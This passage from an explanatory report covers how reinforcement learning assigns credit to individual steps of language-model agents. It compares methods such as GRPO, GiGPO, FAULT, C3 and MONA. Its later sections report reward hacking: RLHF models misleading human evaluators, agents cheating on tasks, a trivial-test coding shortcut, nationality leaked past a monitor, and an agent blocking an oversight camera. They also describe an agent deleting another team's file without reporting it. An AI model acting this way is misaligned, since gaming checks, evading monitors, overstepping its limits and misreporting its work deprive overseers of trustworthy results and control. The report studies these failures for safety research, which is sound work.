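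Uniform credit does best on short tasks. When Zhu and colleagues trained agents to answer questions with at most four actions, GRPO scored 45.7% and FAULT 43.8%. With so few actions, any mistake comes shortly before the verdict. In Fan and colleagues' tests on longer tasks, GRPO-trained agents often kept moving among places they had already visited. Zhang also cites a study in which agents trained on one verdict per task settled into repetitive, safe behavior.

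**Ratings from users.** A user's rating of a whole session is harder to learn from than a simulator's verdict. The user's replies are part of the environment, and a developer can't put the same person through the same conversation eight times. Ratings from eight people with different requests don't form a GRPO group, because a low score may mean that the request was hard or that the person rates strictly. A developer can subtract the average rating for similar requests, but the remaining differences between people add noise. It is also harder to tell which action a user disliked, because the rating may reflect the result, the wait or one irritating message.

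### Comparing actions from a shared state

Zhang's survey covers 56 methods of credit assignment for language models. Some train a critic, which in some cases has access to the reference answer during training. Others show a language model the finished attempt and ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The model's answer is a guess unless someone checks it by rerunning the task.

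GiGPO, the method that Feng and colleagues proposed, needs neither a critic nor extra runs. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, such as the same web page or room. GiGPO collects all the actions that the agent took from each shared situation and compares what followed. If the only reward is a verdict $R$ at the end of an attempt with $T$ actions, the credit for action $t$ is

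$$A_t=A^{\text{whole}}+\omega\Big[\gamma^{T-t}R-\operatorname{mean}\big(\gamma^{T'-t'}R'\big)\Big],$$

where $A^{\text{whole}}$ is the usual GRPO credit for the whole attempt. The mean covers all actions taken from the same situation, and $\gamma$ reduces the verdict a little for each further action before the end. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1. In one version, they also divide the bracket by its standard deviation.

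They illustrate the method with a page of search results. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose the purchase is the fourth action after the agent reaches the results, and $\gamma$ is 0.95:

| Action on the results page | Discounted verdict | Credit from the comparison |
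|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong product | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is reasonable, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit. It ranks below opening the right one only because it delayed the purchase. Favoring shorter paths at least discourages harmless detours, unlike plain uniform credit.

The success rates below are averages over three runs, using the version without division by the standard deviation:

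| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 4.1% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 5.2% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 14.8% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 7.8% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The comparisons added about half a second to a six-minute training round. When Feng and colleagues removed the credit for the whole attempt and kept only the comparisons, success fell substantially on every task, so giving every step the same credit still helped.

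GiGPO depends on situations recurring, and becomes ordinary GRPO if none do. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of situations recurred, partly because untrained agents go in circles. Matching situations can also be misleading, since an agent that returns to a page may have more information than it did the first time. In single runs on ALFWorld by Zhu and colleagues, GiGPO scored 73.9% against GRPO's 49.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model, but slightly lower than GRPO with a smaller one (41.8% against 43.3%).

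### Penalizing diagnosed mistakes

With FAULT, from Zhu and colleagues, an agent can learn from a group of attempts that all failed. GPT-5.6 Sol reads completed attempts and lists the mistakes. The researchers sort these into fixed types and train the agent to diagnose its own attempts in the same way. Each diagnosis must name a step and quote it word for word. A program rejects any diagnosis whose quote doesn't appear in that step, although a correct quote doesn't prove that the step was a mistake.

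FAULT then estimates how costly each type of mistake is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. For one success and one failure, its model of which attempt succeeds has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(1\text{ succeeds},\,2\text{ fails})=\sigma\Big(\sum_k\beta_k(x_{1k}-x_{2k})\Big).$$

Here $x_{1k}$ is the number of mistakes of type $k$ per action in attempt 1. If a mistake is more common in failures, $\beta_k$ is negative, and FAULT gives that type a price in proportion to its size. An attempt's mistakes and their prices determine its total penalty $P$. The share for step $t$ is

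$$\delta_t=P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r},$$

where $h_t$ is the total price of the mistakes at that step. In the lettuce example $P$ was 3.18, and the return to the fridge received 2.60 of it. A success earns 10 points and the full method caps the penalty at 9, so a successful attempt always keeps a higher score than a failed one.

The penalty for each mistake reflects how strongly that mistake is associated with failure, not whether it causes failure. The agent's most common mistake was forgetting which places it had already searched. At first, this was slightly more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so its penalty started at zero. By the first update of the penalties during training, it had become the mistake most strongly linked to failure.

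To measure how evenly each method spreads its credit, Zhu and colleagues used normalized entropy. If $w_t$ is step $t$'s share of the credit, ignoring signs, the measure is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln T}\sum_t w_t\ln w_t.$$

It is 1 when all steps get equal shares and 0 when one step gets everything. All three methods in the table started from the same model, which had already learned to diagnose mistakes:

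| Measure | GRPO | GiGPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normalized entropy, groups with identical outcomes | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Success on ALFWorld | 71.6% | 80.6% | 91.0% |
| Correct purchases on WebShop | 66.4% | 68.0% | 71.5% |
| Correct answers to search questions | 45.7% | 46.5% | 43.8% |

GRPO's entropy of 0.91 comes only from a small extra penalty for invalid actions, since identical outcomes give it no other credit. FAULT's figure covers only its penalties, while the other two cover all the credit their methods assign.

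Concentrated credit is useful only if it falls on the right step. A separate language model labeled one step as decisive in each of 300 failed attempts per method. FAULT's largest penalty fell on that step in 82 attempts and GiGPO's in 21, while choosing randomly among 30 steps would match about 10. GiGPO's largest penalty typically came five steps too late, because the method penalizes a failed attempt wherever it crosses the path of a successful one. The labels are also uncertain, as the model's two answers were within one step of each other 75% of the time when it labeled 48 attempts again.

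The success rates come from single training runs and depend heavily on the shared starting model, which was trained in diagnosis. Without that training, GRPO reached only 49.3% on ALFWorld. The training added 22 points, and FAULT's step credit added another 19. An earlier design that spread the diagnostic penalty over every step reached 77.6%, but it also differed from FAULT in other ways.

FAULT sometimes penalizes a useful action. In one successful run, the agent tried three times to heat a tomato and wrongly assumed that the heating had worked. It then examined the tomato, found it cold and corrected the mistake. FAULT put 89% of the penalty on the failed heating attempts, but also put 10% on the examination that revealed the mistake.

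**Asking whether a step made progress.** Fan and colleagues prompt a general-purpose model, without training it in diagnosis, to estimate the probability that each step made progress. They then standardize the estimates and add them to GRPO's credit. Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Both this model and FAULT's diagnoser are given the outcome, so both could show the outcome bias seen in human raters.

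The comparison group matters here too. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score worse on average than searches. Comparing all actions with one another would therefore teach the agent to keep browsing. Fan and colleagues saw this gap in the average scores before the first update, and on WebShop they compared purchases only with other purchases.

### Changing one message in a team

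In a team of agents, one verdict also has to cover the contributions of several models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure what a message contributed by replacing it and running the rest of the task again. Their method, C3, returns to the point just before the message, samples several alternatives and lets the other agents finish the task from each. With $n$ alternatives and equal numbers of continuations, the credit for alternative $j$ is

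$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\hat Q_k,$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is the average verdict on its continuations. This applies the idea of resampling lines of reasoning to whole messages.

The estimate is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and which agent acts. Random events cause no bias if each rerun draws them afresh in the right proportions. If an outside system has changed and the record doesn't show how, the estimate may be biased.

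Chen and colleagues tested C3 on two agents that solve mathematics problems together, one writing a plan and the other carrying it out. C3 ranked alternative messages using four continuations each, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with an independent one based on 16 new continuations. Two independent rankings with 16 continuations each agreed at 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest correlation the test could show. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, though it needs no new continuations once trained.

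For $c$ continuations of each alternative, the random error in the credit has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the verdict after a given message. With four alternatives, four continuations each and a success rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.29. The formula doesn't contain the number of agents, but early messages in longer chains are still harder to judge because they affect the result less. When Chen and colleagues ranked the first agent's messages twice, using separate continuations, the rankings correlated at 0.64 in a team of two and 0.01 in a chain of ten.

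They also trained the two-agent team with three kinds of credit, using eight complete or partial runs per problem:

| Credit | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from a critic | 69.3% | 92.9% |
| One shared score for the team | 74.5% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 93.4% |

C3 used 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs with the shared score, because several solutions could start from the same plan. The shared score did just as well on the easier GSM8K problems. The agents exchanged text and didn't act on an outside system, so the experiments don't test C3 under the conditions that make agent tasks hardest to repeat.

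Few methods yet assign credit to single messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 works collected up to May, of which only C3 explicitly estimated what would have happened with a different message. Systems in use are also much larger than those in C3's tests. The Chinese company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps.

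### Finding the decisive error afterwards

To repair an agent, developers need to find the action that went wrong in a particular run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this ability called Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper calls an error decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and everything after it also gone right. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

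Three experts labeled the failures. Each first worked alone and marked the cases they were unsure about, which made up 15% to 30% of their labels. The experts discussed those until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The labeling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure.

Language models did poorly at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, while random guessing averages about 12%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero. But across one system's failures, every method correctly identified the agent that had made the most decisive errors, so the combined judgments could guide improvements even though most claims about single steps were wrong.

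By 2026, methods had improved considerably. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps instead of asking a model to judge the whole log at once:

| Method | Correct step, automatically designed teams | Correct step, hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, 2025 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| FALAT, 2026 | 46.0% | 29.1% |

Larger models alone did not reliably find the cause of a failure in FALAT's tests. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant details before a model reads the log. It reports that the model then correctly identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases, but the step at fault in only 50.0%.

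Newer tests are larger, but some are easier than they appear. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This shows that the error mattered, so no expert has to judge whether it did. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the insertions leave traces. In runs from two agent systems, a simple classifier that read one step at a time identified the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A high score on such runs therefore doesn't show that a model can find errors that arise naturally.

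### When several errors combine

A failure may have no single decisive step. Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong date at step 3 and in the wrong city at step 9, and it can't cancel either choice. Under the Who&When rule, the decisive step is step 3, because the task would have succeeded if the agent had corrected that step and done everything afterwards correctly, including step 9. But if this agent gets the city wrong 80% of the time, correcting only the date and letting it continue would lead to success in one run out of five.

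Using the advantage gives a third answer. Suppose the agent gets the date right half the time. Its chance of success before step 3 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the wrong date has an advantage of −0.1. The task is then already lost, so the wrong city has an advantage of zero. In runs where the date is right, the wrong city has an advantage of −0.2. Over many runs, the agent can learn that both choices are mistakes, but a report on this one failure would list only the date as a mistake.

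Researchers have begun to allow for such cases. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reviewed 263 failed programming tasks and gave each a primary label for the earliest mistake that explained the outcome. It added secondary labels for later problems, such as testing the wrong part of the program or further changing code that was already broken.

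Sometimes a failure comes from the interaction between agents, or from the software that connects them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that a single agent is responsible, and adds that combining the verdicts of several automated judges doesn't make them reliable. It accepts tentative automatic labels for sorting minor failures, but if a label would change a reported result or assign responsibility within an organization, it calls for a named person to decide.

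## Which shortcuts does outcome credit teach?

Outcome credit mainly teaches shortcuts that exploit the judge's errors. Copying the verdict to every step can also reinforce useless habits such as padding, but few experiments have isolated that effect.

A *learned shortcut* is behavior that earns a good verdict without doing what the verdict was meant to reward. It can come from a mistaken verdict or from giving every step the same credit. If the behavior would still be reinforced when each step got its exact advantage, the cause is a mistaken verdict. For example, if a judge accepts a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, the sentences that convinced the judge have a positive advantage, so even perfect credit assignment would reinforce them. If exact advantages would remove the pressure towards the behavior, the cause is the shared credit.

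### Answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of. They trained models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with about two simple tests, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

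Then 35 evaluators judged answers within three minutes each, and 10 students judged programs within ten minutes each:

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
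| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the training reward, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison changed the verdict, which suggests that the verdict caused the difference.

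However, the size of the effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and prone to *reward hacking* (exploiting a flawed reward). When they corrected one of the experiments, partly by switching to a newer model, accuracy rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. But they re-ran only one setting, so it is unclear how much of the other results would hold up.

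*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading selections of true facts. If the evaluator gives a misleading response full marks, the verdict is wrong no matter how training divides the credit among steps.

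### Pictures that please a scorer

Image generators can exploit automatic judges in the same way. DenseGRPO's declines in image quality, described earlier, show that crediting steps separately doesn't prevent this.

The CANDOR experiments identify the cause more clearly. They kept uniform credit and changed only the reward, so the model's shift to simpler pictures came from the reward.

### How often agents cheat

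Agents have more ways to get a good verdict dishonestly, because they can act on the files and programs used to judge them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

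In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. Judged only on free space, the run would count as a success, and the deletion would have a large positive advantage. Training on that verdict would therefore reinforce the deletion under exact step credit as well as uniform credit.

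But the cheating rates don't show which credit rule produced the behavior, because they come from finished models that differ in their training data, rewards and safety training. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions and the setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The rate fell to 8.5% with a prompt that listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, although four models cheated more.

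Other agents' behavior also affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of these differences came from further training.

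The detection method also affects the numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls its rates lower bounds because the language model that reviews the runs may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model.

We therefore can't attribute these cheating rates to either cause, but they do show how unreliable a pass can be as a verdict. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, agents passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. If a developer had trained on those passes, more than a third of the rewarded trajectories would have included cheating.

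### Padding, detours and repaired mistakes

Uniform credit rewards every needless step in a successful run, which suggests that it should teach models to pad their work. But like the harmless detours discussed earlier, padding gains nothing on average. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, whether or not it restates the question along the way. With the success rate as the baseline, the restatement gets +0.4 in a successful attempt and −0.6 in a failed one. Its average credit is

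$$0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0.$$

Perfect step credit wouldn't remove the padding either, because the padding's exact advantage is also zero. To discourage padding, the verdict has to include a penalty for length. The same applies to a mistake the model always repairs, but mistakes that sometimes go unrepaired get negative credit on average, as in the earlier five-step task.

Sharing credit adds random pushes that exact advantages would not produce. In the earlier group of eight attempts, a habit that happened to accompany success earned a total credit of +2. With small groups, a useless habit can spread through a run of such accidents. Once every attempt includes the habit, training can no longer compare attempts with and without it.

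The original GRPO rule divides each answer's credit by its length, which systematically favors long failures. A token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Suppose two equally wrong answers are identical for 99 tokens, and then one stops at token 100 while the other continues to token 1,000. Training discourages the decision to stop ten times as strongly as the decision to continue. When both answers are right, training rewards stopping early more strongly. Giving all tokens in the group equal weight removes this difference without changing the verdict, so the bias comes from how credit is shared among tokens.

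Yang and colleagues, who developed InT, argue that blaming every step of a failed solution can make models wordier or lead them to abandon an approach too early. They cite other studies for these patterns but didn't isolate the effect of blaming every step. They also cite findings that failed attempts run 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. But harder problems produce both longer attempts and more failures, and a length limit can turn an unfinished solution into a failure. We can't tell from these observations how much of the problem comes from blaming every step.

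Comparisons between credit rules provide somewhat better evidence. SSVPO, which divides credit by Shapley values, produces shorter solutions. This suggests that better credit can reduce needless reasoning, though the reported reduction in tokens is a best case.

For agents, comparing GRPO with GiGPO doesn't isolate the effect of how credit is shared. GiGPO discourages detours partly by reducing the verdict for each further action, so it changes the verdict as well as the sharing.

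### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

If a mistaken verdict rewards a multi-step plan, better credit assignment makes the problem worse because it identifies which early steps set up the undeserved reward. Some researchers therefore argue that an overseer should judge the process, and that credit for the outcome shouldn't flow back to earlier steps at all.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make this argument about future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward, but they can do this only if they detect the bad behavior. Ordinary process supervision doesn't solve the problem either. If training adds up step scores over the whole trajectory, it still favors a step that looks good to the overseer but sets up an undeserved reward later.

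MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Myopic optimization means that training improves each step only for the reward attached to that step. Non-myopic approval means that this reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best step in state $s_t$ is

$$\arg\max_a\big[r(s_t,a)+\mathbb{E}\,V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

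where $r$ is the immediate reward and $V$ is the value of what follows. MONA replaces that value with the overseer's approval $r^A$:

$$\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The training procedure has four stages:

1. The model produces a complete trajectory.
2. The developer splits it into single steps.
3. Each step gets its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which must not depend on what actually happened afterwards.
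4. An ordinary policy-gradient update treats each step as a complete task of its own.

The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns the early steps of a plan only if the overseer can see why they are useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence all of them.

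### Easy tests, loan decisions and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards, so the experiments isolate the effect of passing later rewards back to earlier steps.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. The program's score depended on how many of these tests it passed. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem, and this score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

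Suppose ten copies of an easy test and ten varied tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the resulting programs pass 100% and 60% of their tests:

| | Ten copies of an easy test | Ten varied tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score for the tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Score for the program | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.09 |

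Ordinary training favors the easy tests. MONA doesn't penalize them, but gives the model no reason to prefer them.

In the MONA experiment, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times after about 500 training steps. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model got a higher training reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This result held over ten runs of each method. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer because it already wrote such programs well, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would in normal training.

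A model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

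MONA reached roughly this limit, while ordinary training exceeded it. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either model's summaries. But changing only the nationality in the applications sharply lowered the ordinarily trained model's score and barely changed MONA's, so the ordinarily trained model had passed the information on indirectly.

The monitor's penalty probably did not cause this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The later reward for the decision was enough to teach the first step to pass the information on.

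An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the task after one box goes in, but the agent can block its view with the other box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzed results released by the original researchers. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

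The verdict was mistaken in all three settings, yet changing only how credit was assigned removed the shortcut. So when a shortcut takes several steps, the harm a mistaken verdict does depends on the credit rule. This evidence comes from settings built to contain such a shortcut. In a fourth setting, where two agents bid in auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the expected collusion, so the setting couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

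### What MONA gives up

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using outcomes to approve steps. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision of a frozen model that read the summary. The shortcut returned, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

This rules out methods, including Math-Shepherd, that estimate a step's value by finishing the solution many times. They try to measure a step's effect on the verdict as accurately as possible. For MONA, that accuracy is dangerous whenever the verdict is wrong, because a step that sets up an undeserved success does raise the chance of a good verdict.

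The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its early steps as useful. Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's "Move 37" as an example. Top players at first thought this move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have discouraged it.

MONA can still do more than copy the overseer. Recognizing a good step can be easier than inventing one, and if approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. If approval equals the next state's value under the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy. But these guarantees require exact values, and people can only estimate them.

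Developers can recover some performance by crediting each step with rewards from the next few steps. In the camera task, when approval was noisy, a longer horizon made the agent better at completing the task but also more likely to block the camera. The longer horizon was unnecessary when the overseer was perfect.

Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. In the best run with calibrated predictions, the agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the failure to too little training. The pilot runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so we can't tell from them how much a well-trained overseer would reduce performance.

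MONA also can't prevent a shortcut that takes only one step. In the coding task, a model could pass varied tests by writing their expected answers directly into the program. A chatbot's persuasive wrong answer is also a single step, so MONA wouldn't have prevented the behavior Wen and colleagues describe. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because the risks were still limited and developers could monitor for reward hacking instead.

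### Step scores can be exploited too

Judging steps gives the model another score to exploit. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using several kinds of step reward. When they used a standard process reward model (PRM) or PQM, which learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The model had learned to write very long, repetitive solutions.

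Adding up positive scores is one way this can happen. If a valid line earns 0.9 and the model repeats it ten times, the repetitions add 9 points without any progress toward the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, conditional reward modeling (CRM), avoids this. It estimates $h_t$, the probability that the solution first goes irreparably wrong at step $t$, given that it was still on track before. The reward for the step and the estimated chance of a right answer after $T$ steps are

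$$r_t=\log(1-h_t),\qquad S_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

The rewards add up to $\log S_T$. No reward can be above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total. If each repeated line has an estimated 1% chance of ruining the solution, ten repetitions lower the total by about 0.1.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training:

| Training reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
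| Final answer only | 76.2 | 30.0 |
| PRM step scores | 71.6 | 10.0 |
| PQM step scores | 72.0 | 13.3 |
| CRM step scores | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| CRM step scores and final answer | 80.4 | 33.3 |

Rewarding steps with PRM or PQM scores did worse than checking only the final answer, so crediting each step can hurt when the step judge is unreliable. CRM did better, but its lead over answer checking on AIME 2024 is only four problems out of 30. All three step judges learned from the same labelled solutions, so the differences come from how they turned the labels into rewards.

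These results don't directly refute MONA, because Zhang and colleagues' training passed later step rewards back to earlier steps. In MONA, each step gets only its own score, so the step that starts a loop wouldn't be rewarded for later repetitions. But an overseer who approves each repetition would still reinforce the loop. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has an incentive to make its current step look more useful than it is. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can also make that reasoning a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

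A stronger overseer might recognize more good steps, but it can also bring the shortcut back. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that forecasts how well a step will turn out. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary conveyed nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up its approval without telling the developer why. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which may be difficult if a very capable system can do serious damage in one short action.
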